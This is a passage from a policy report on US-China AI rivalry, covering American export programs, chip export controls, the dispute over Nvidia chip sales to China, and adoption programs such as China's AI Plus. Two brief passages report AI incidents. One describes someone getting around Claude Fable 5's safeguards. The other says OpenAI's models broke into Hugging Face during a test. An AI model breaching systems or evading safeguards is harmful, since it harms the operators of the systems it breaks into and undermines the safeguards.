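Market share still depends partly on the frontier. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a public ranking of models that write code for websites. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race.

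### What the export program had delivered

An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which the government has since renamed the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". From April to June 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages covering every layer of the AI stack. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) sets out the conditions. In principle, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value had to be American, and the models had to come from American-controlled companies. Packages could not include Chinese open-weight models. A foreign "national champion" could lead on one layer in its home country, so the French company Mistral might supply the model in a package for France.

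The Commerce Department received 78 applications to the US AI export program. An official quoted in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) said that was three times the number the department expected. Former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to Politico, as cited by GPPi.

Commerce selected 33 groups on November 16, about 16 months into the program, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft and IBM. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the groups will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Selection does not come with an export contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route, for groups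 pursuing a single deal, was due to open on November 30.

Larger deals have been negotiated directly. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November 23 agreement to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, including up to 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate there.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Figures in *America's AI Exports Program*, by the American think tank IFP, make that plausible. By 2025, American companies already accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centers outside the United States. The two agencies likely to finance the program have about $305 billion to lend over six years, for projects of every kind, while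 the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP would therefore concentrate the program's help on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and judge the program by whether data centers open, fill up and keep their customers. A one-gigawatt project in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, has reportedly stalled.

Export controls complicate this plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The rule, which took effect three days after Commerce named the 33 groups, exempts companies with American headquarters if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that an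 American competitor in Brazil can import without one. American chipmakers may lose some sales, but the rule pushes customers toward American-run clouds, which are harder to leave.

### How supply becomes influence

A customer that has built its software and trained its staff around one cloud has to redo much of that work to change suppliers. IFP calls this "stickiness" and prefers cloud services to plain chip sales because of it. A Chinese competitor would have to match the cloud's hardware, platform and applications all at once, whereas a country that only buys American chips can run Chinese software on them. A cloud operator can also revoke access.

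Setting standards is a slower way to compete. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China opens radio frequencies to its own factories and ports, demonstrates the results, and then promotes rules abroad that suit Chinese equipment. Brazil, India and countries in the European Union have signaled that they will follow China in giving part of the 6-gigahertz band to mobile networks, whereas the United States reserved the entire band for Wi-Fi.

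The leverage a supplier gains from threatening to cut off a customer is limited to what it would cost the customer to find a replacement, including the losses in the meantime. Using the threat also encourages customers to prepare for the next one. In 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, someone found a way around its safeguards, and American export controls forced the company to suspend the model for everyone. The US government later lifted the restrictions, but Rhodium reports a backlash among companies and middle powers, which saw that they could lose a model overnight.

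A downloaded model creates much less dependence, because its developer cannot take the copy back and the user can often replace it cheaply. The developer of Sunflower, a model for local languages in Uganda, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run, and could handle speech and fit on a phone. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing Chinese technology for what it offers rather than siding with China, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

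Users still depend on the developer for future versions, and they have to redo their adaptations when they change models. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses. Rhodium expects Beijing to try to use the popularity of Chinese models to sell Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centers. Data center sales are a long way off. Huawei has reportedly tried to export small numbers of AI chips to the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but the efforts fizzled under the threat of American retaliation.

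### The reach of Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 31 percent for American ones. The Chinese models were downloaded more than 2 billion times, and Qwen accounted for about two thirds of those downloads. Munga adds that developers have made more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's.

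These figures show what developers like to build on, but they are a poor measure of use. One company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while another downloads it repeatedly only to run tests. The count also leaves out closed models, including the strongest American ones.

Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their price. Rhodium reports that companies increasingly keep expensive American models for difficult work and send routine tasks to Chinese ones, which can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90 percent. Open-weight models also give companies more control because they can run them on their own machines. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It contained the attack by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu,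 on its own machines.

The strategy's weakness is that free downloads earn almost nothing. Chinese developers need money for compute, but if they charge more or restrict their licenses, they lose some of what attracted foreign users.

### Several races at once

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Rhodium's comparison, which covers the supply chain from raw materials to finished devices, suggests where China might succeed. It compares China with the "G7+", meaning the G7 countries, the rest of the EU and six other partners, including Taiwan and South Korea.

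| Layer | Rhodium's rating | One indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | By 2030 China will have enough power to match American compute, even with less efficient chips |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Taiwan's TSMC has over 11 times the advanced capacity of Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC |
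| Cloud | G7+ dominant | American companies outspent Chinese ones 10 to 1 on AI data centers in 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | The United States released 45 notable models in 2025 and China 31 |
| Networks | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 47 percent of smartphone exports in 2023 |

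Rhodium's "parity" rating for models covers output and adoption as well as performance, and Rhodium still finds American models ahead on performance. The ratings also count allies' strengths as American, although those allies may not always cooperate.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026, RAND) uses a list of five contests from earlier RAND work: developing artificial general intelligence, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the global AI ecosystem, applying AI to military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson adds that some damaging failures become inevitable as organizations connect AI agents to already complicated systems, so a country should maximize the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the damage.

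A country that manages accidents well could therefore overtake one that started earlier. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The leader loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, while the follower starts two years later but loses only 20. After *t* years the leader has gained 60*t* and the follower 80(*t* − 2), so the follower catches up after eight years. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the leader never learns from its accidents and cannot use its two-year head start to stop the follower. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage would reject the last assumption.

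Counting five races corrects the habit of watching only one, but leaves open what a government should do when the races conflict. For example, requiring licenses for chip exports to Brazil may protect the American lead at the expense of market share. Jackson partly answers this by arguing that resilience helps in all five races.

### What Beijing wants

China's official policy treats AI mainly as an industrial tool. The AI Plus program promotes its use throughout the economy, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping repeated the country's support for open-source AI. That support is hard to reconcile with a plan to monopolize superintelligence, since open releases give rivals models close to China's best.

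Chinese companies are more ambitious. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees that month that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek has the same goal, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that the gap with American companies came mainly from a lack of compute.

This shortage makes Beijing's intentions hard to judge. A government that saw AI as a tool for factories would promote cheap, practical models, but so might one that wanted superintelligence and couldn't get the chips. China's openness is also ambiguous, because a country that is behind has less to lose by sharing its models. If China had plenty of chips, its intentions would be clearer from whether it gave them to a few laboratories for enormous training runs or spread them among companies that use AI.

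Beijing now also has a security reason to care about the frontier. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said that Claude Mythos put China under "one-way transparency" because Americans could find flaws in Chinese software while China could not find flaws in theirs. A government can want such a model for defense without believing in superintelligence. The evidence so far suggests that Beijing puts industry first and does not want to fall far behind, but has not begun a national drive for superintelligence. This only partly reassures the lead-centric side, which worries about what Beijing would do if it changed its mind.

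### Countries that cannot reach the frontier

For most governments, the cheapest option is to adopt other countries' models and spend their own money on skills and infrastructure. They lose little by doing this if the diffusion-centric framing is right. They can make it easier to switch by using several suppliers, and IFP expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to hedge between the United States and China. If the lead-centric framing is right, adopters may grow richer but still have no defense against whoever controls the best systems.

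A country can also specialize in something the leaders need. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply about 85 percent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and the Dutch company ASML makes advanced machines for printing chips. Such a position is most valuable in a lead-centric world, where a country could trade it for access to frontier models. But the country's government can only make that trade if it controls the asset. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the servicing of export-controlled machines in Chinese factories, even if their governments objected.

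Specialists in industrial software, such as Germany's SAP and Siemens, have more to gain if wide use of AI matters most. GPPi suggests Europe could promote companies like these as members of the American export groups, which would bring them customers but might tie them more closely to American suppliers.

Countries can pool resources, but proposals differ on which ones to include. Rhodium recommends that the United States and its allies combine their demand and production, because no Western market alone can match China's. GPPi raises the possibility of Europe working with similarly placed countries, partly to limit American leverage. Either approach would take years, since rare earth mines outside China, for example, need about eight years to open. Pooling therefore suits a long contest much better than one that superintelligence might settle by 2030.

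Building sovereign capacity can mean anything from renting a server to running a national frontier laboratory. A country using an open-weight model is protected from a sudden shutoff of the model, but it could still lose its supply of chips. IFP proposes American data centers in the customer's country, with hardware that protects data during processing. This addresses privacy better than supply, since an American operator could still withdraw. According to the Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri warn that many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves rather than accept Washington's version.

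A government that funds its own developers gains flexibility, but GPPi notes that it has to spend more and, for now, accept weaker models. That lag is acceptable if adoption matters most, but a national model that arrives a year late offers little protection if a few months at the frontier are decisive. And if influence comes from market share, each country that supplies itself reduces American influence, which may be why Trump administration officials have openly criticized Europe's efforts to build its own supply.

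## Export controls and the sale of downgraded Nvidia chips to China

Winning customers abroad conflicts most sharply with protecting a lead when the customer is China, because a chip sold there adds to both American market share and a rival's compute. Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that were just weak enough to be legal under US export controls, and the US government has repeatedly changed the limits, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

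### How the rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to ship China any chip that exceeds its performance thresholds. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review gives an exporter that meets the conditions a real chance of approval.

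The first thresholds, set in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the connections and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s. In October 2023, BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion, which ended sales of both chips. It also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the license requirement for such equipment to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

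Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations and makes up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. If a chip can handle numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

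Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training frontier models in 2023 and 2024, can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 change to the controls, can do 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

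A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license whatever its size, and the H100 has more than three times that. A lower tier starts at 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below it. BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters, to stop companies from getting around the rules by selling many small, powerful chips. A chip with a density of at least 3.2 needs a license if its TPP is 1,600 or more. The H20 is large, at about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9, which is below that threshold too.

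### Why a weak chip can run models well

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP but 19 percent more memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 |

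During training, a chip works on a large batch of text at once and does many calculations with each number it fetches, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast training runs. A trained model answers a question one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch all the parameters the model uses. When serving a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, so it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

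If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the chip must fetch 70 gigabytes from memory for every token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a single user to at most 57 tokens per second on the H20 and 48 on the H100. The H20 has enough computing capacity for about 2,100 tokens per second.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. In the same example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, so a busy service gets far more output from an H100. Long conversations favor the H20 again, because the chip has to fetch each user's data separately.

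The distinction between training and running models has also become less useful. Developers now improve their models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers, and most of that work is running the model. A chip that runs models well therefore helps a company approach the frontier as well as serve its customers.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Six days later Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for H20s and parts that it could no longer use.

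In July the government reversed itself, and Nvidia announced that it expected to get its licenses. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, so the reversal was partly a concession.

In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payments also did nothing for security, because they didn't make the chips any less useful to Chinese laboratories.

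By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the H20 or shut it down remotely, and Nvidia denied that anyone could. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to justify buying H20s instead of domestic chips. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

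Nvidia was meanwhile working on a stronger chip for China, the B30A. It would have used Blackwell, Nvidia's newest design at the time, with one piece of silicon instead of the two in the flagship B300, and about half the B300's computing power. President Trump had suggested allowing a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Critics replied that a buyer could install two B30As in place of each B300. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, Trump said they had not discussed Blackwell. In November, *The Information* reported that the White House would not allow Nvidia to sell the B30A to China.

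On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, but it has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and much faster memory. Eight months after blocking the H20, the government had agreed to allow sales of a chip with nearly seven times its TPP. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s.

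BIS formally moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on January 15, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The new limits were a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X falls just under them. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips, and could ship China no more than half as much of a product as they had shipped to those customers. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an independent American laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and that exporters had to list any intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Because the chips had to enter the United States for testing, the government could collect its 25 percent as an import tariff and avoid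 the ban on taxing exports.

### What sellers and opponents assumed

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, when Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent in four years. Developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and by Huang's estimate about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips instead, Huawei gets the revenue, bug reports and software it needs to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huawei can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but it uses about four times as much electricity.

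Opponents answered that China's main shortage was compute and that the sales would relieve it. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by the former US official Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and, because Nvidia was growing faster, only 2 percent in 2027.

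IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates how H200 sales would affect the US advantage in new AI compute. If the United States exported no AI chips to China and stopped smuggling, it would add between 21 and 49 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and how much developers use Blackwell's support for 4-bit arithmetic. The low end also assumes sales far larger than any that have taken place.

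Much of the dispute is about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Nvidia sells China *N* units of computing power, and each unit displaces a share *d* of a unit that Huawei would have sold, China's total grows by *N*(1 − *d*). Opponents of the sales put *d* near zero, since Huawei's factories limit its output and Chinese companies will buy everything it can make. That argument is persuasive for the next year or two. The case for selling is stronger over a longer period, because lost customers could leave Huawei with less money to build new factories and improve its software. However, Beijing can protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does, as it did in 2025 by turning away chips that Chinese companies wanted. That decision suggests that Beijing takes dependence on American technology as seriously as Lutnick hoped.

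Opponents of the sales make a lead-centric case, since they treat compute as the path to power. The sellers usually argue from market share, which is not quite the diffusion-centric argument. Someone who holds the diffusion-centric framing and sees China as a rival could well oppose the sales, because China's AI Plus program needs chips to run models in factories and hospitals, and the H20 runs them well. On that view, the H20 helps China more than its low TPP suggests.

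A seller can also accept the lead-centric premise and argue that sales protect the lead by funding Nvidia's research and slowing Huawei's. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), prepared for a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang wanted the world's AI to run on American technology but added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The condition on quantity matters more, because a buyer can make up for older chips by installing more of them. Opponents can also test that condition by measuring how much computing power the US government has allowed companies to sell to China.

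Huang had a skeptical audience. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, says the race is "not simply about market share" but about preserving American dominance for generations.

### Licenses approved, chips delivered

In November 2026 Brian Mast, a Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released license records that the government normally keeps confidential. They show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

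The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, counting their subsidiaries, and Alibaba 75,000. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which together account for about 31 percent of the total, are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

Delivery of all the approved chips would have greatly increased China's supply. If they were all H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of almost 5.9 million H20s. It would also be more than five times what Huawei could have produced in 2025, assuming Huawei made Kessler's limit of 200,000 chips, each with the TPP of its best chip, roughly 12,500.

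Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables, dated May 11, mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. If five companies each received that many, China got about 6 percent of what Washington had approved. The records are therefore good evidence of what the Trump administration was willing to sell, but not of how much compute China gained.

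### Smuggled chips and rented chips

At the December hearing, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

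A Chinese company could also legally use restricted chips by renting them in another country's data center. The export rules covered the shipment of chips, so they didn't apply when a programmer in Beijing used a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The House voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies may even have bought the chips themselves. According to Quartz (2026), this became possible in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule for chips. A year later, BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed licenses abroad since 2023. The guidance let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had (Holland & Knight, 2026), so any chips the subsidiaries had bought could stay in use.

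A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses the renting of chips through remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, in one data center or several linked ones.

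That is the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could serve a modest number of customers or run experiments on that many chips, but frontier developers train on tens of thousands or more. Data centers that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, so the threshold could still change.

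Moonshot has given the clearest indication of how much the rule might slow Chinese AI developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. This is the company's own forecast, relayed anonymously, and Moonshot may find other suppliers, but the forecast deserves some weight because Moonshot knows how much compute its next model needs.

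### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon put stricter limits into law through the annual defense bill. The Senate added the AI Overwatch Act to its version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing promptly denounced that bill and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

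Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills but had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. If it becomes law this month, the ban could lapse as early as mid-2028, when Blackwell will be more than three years old. The ban would therefore keep China several years behind in chips without cutting it off permanently.

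The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad. This would help prevent smuggling, but it would also confirm part of what China's regulator suspected about the H20 in 2025 and give Beijing another reason to steer companies toward Huawei. Nvidia has already said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

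The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and gives allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators have softened it, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. It may matter more than the other two in the long run, because China's ability to replace Nvidia depends on chipmaking machines.

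### From chips to models

According to Rhodium, Washington has used export controls against a model at least once, forcing Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 temporarily. This went further than any chip rule because it cut off people who were only using the model on Anthropic's own servers.

It has not become a general policy. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), but the November 2026 rule removed that requirement. The US government now has stricter rules for renting chips than for exporting the weights of a model trained on them, though the Fable episode suggests that it can act quickly if a particular model alarms officials.

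On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

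The draft fits China's mixed strategy fairly well. It lets companies keep winning users abroad while giving the state a way to hold back models it considers too valuable or too dangerous to release. The draft's effect will depend on whether "simpler" licensing for open models means filling in a form or seeking approval that officials can refuse.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

The United States has far more compute than China, five times as much in May 2025 by Segal's figures. That ratio counts installed chips, whereas IFP's much larger ratios compare the chips each country would add in a year. Neither measure shows how much of the gap the export controls caused, since American companies also spend far more on data centers. Both also omit some of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

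The best evidence that the controls have an effect is that Chinese companies go out of their way to get around them. They rent chips in other countries, and some buyers have paid smugglers, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were plentiful and as good as the restricted ones. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for access to its models because it did not have enough servers. That August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's.

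On the other hand, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones for most of the time the controls have existed. This does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies had several other sources of chips:

- **Stockpiles.** Liang's hedge fund bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls, and Chinese companies rushed to order H20s before the 2025 restriction.
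- **Legal sales.** Nvidia sold H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025.
- **Smuggling.** The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China the year before, but it considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible.
- **Huawei's chips**, some of which were not really domestic. TSMC unwittingly made more than 2 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, ordered through an intermediary.

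Controls with so many loopholes are weak evidence of what strict ones would do. The existing controls probably slowed Chinese companies somewhat, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips. Chinese companies also partly made up for the shortage with more efficient methods and by distilling American models. The controls may have limited the use of AI more than the quality of the best models, because a company that is short of chips can still put most of them into one training run and serve fewer customers.

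The effect of the controls on China's chip industry is just as hard to isolate. Beijing was subsidizing domestic chips long before 2022, but the controls gave private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent a reason to buy them. The limits on chipmaking machines hold the industry back by restricting how many good chips Huawei and its partner SMIC can produce. If McGuire's estimates are right, Huawei has been growing while falling further behind Nvidia.

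Chinese developers are now losing most of these sources. The early stockpiles are aging, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, and the rule on renting takes full effect in February. If Congress also passes the three bills, Chinese developers will have fewer ways to get American computing power in 2027 than in any year since the controls began. If Moonshot and DeepSeek still release strong models at their usual pace, the argument that compute is China's main constraint will look much weaker.

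## National programs to spread AI through government and industry

Adoption programs try to get more out of AI at home, whereas export controls limit what a rival can do with it. Adoption programs are the main policy that follows from the diffusion-centric framing, although governments that care mostly about the frontier run them too. A program can fail because nobody uses what it offers, or because people use it but go on working as before. Most official figures show only the first kind of failure.

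### The tools and the obstacles they address

Companies and ministries put off using AI for different reasons, so governments combine several tools.

| Tool | Obstacle | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | New suppliers lack a large first customer, and agencies buy slowly | The agency comes to depend on one supplier |
| Training | Staff and managers don't know what AI can do or how to check its work | Short courses teach products that soon change |
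| Subsidized compute | Researchers and small companies can't afford enough chips | Chips sit idle if nobody nearby needs them |
| Shared data | Useful records are scattered, incompatible or legally off limits | Owners have little reason to share their best data |
| Regulatory sandboxes | A company doesn't know if its product is legal, and the regulator doesn't know if it is safe | A product that works in a small trial can fail in wide use |
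| Targets for ministries and state firms | Officials gain little from change and risk blame if it goes wrong | Officials meet the target with token use |
| Help for small companies | They can't spare the money or staff to find out what is worth buying | Much of the money goes to companies that would have bought anyway |

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed.

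Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, argue that too many governments try to build every layer of AI themselves. They recommend that each country choose two or three industries where it is already strong and use public purchasing to bring AI into them. Bangladesh, for example, could use cameras and AI to check the quality of its garments, then move into technical fabrics. Their advice rests on patterns in where countries have specialized. These patterns are reasonable evidence about what tends to happen, but weaker evidence that officials can choose the right industries in advance.

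### China's AI Plus initiative

China has set the most ambitious targets. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), issued in August, launched AI Plus across science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

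The document lists nearly all the tools in the table but contains no budget. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains that the leadership uses such plans to announce a priority, and local officials who want promotion then look for ways to act on it. After a national AI plan in 2017, a police bureau in Beijing bought software to track people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Many of these projects waste money, but Sheehan thinks that together they sped up the industry. They also spread AI to uses many people would not count as progress. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, notes that technology for "social governance" in China generally means surveillance.

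Ministries have since turned the general plan into narrower ones. In manufacturing, they will select 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy, according to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that the industry ministry released a plan for software companies in September 2026. The plan's goals for 2028 include AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

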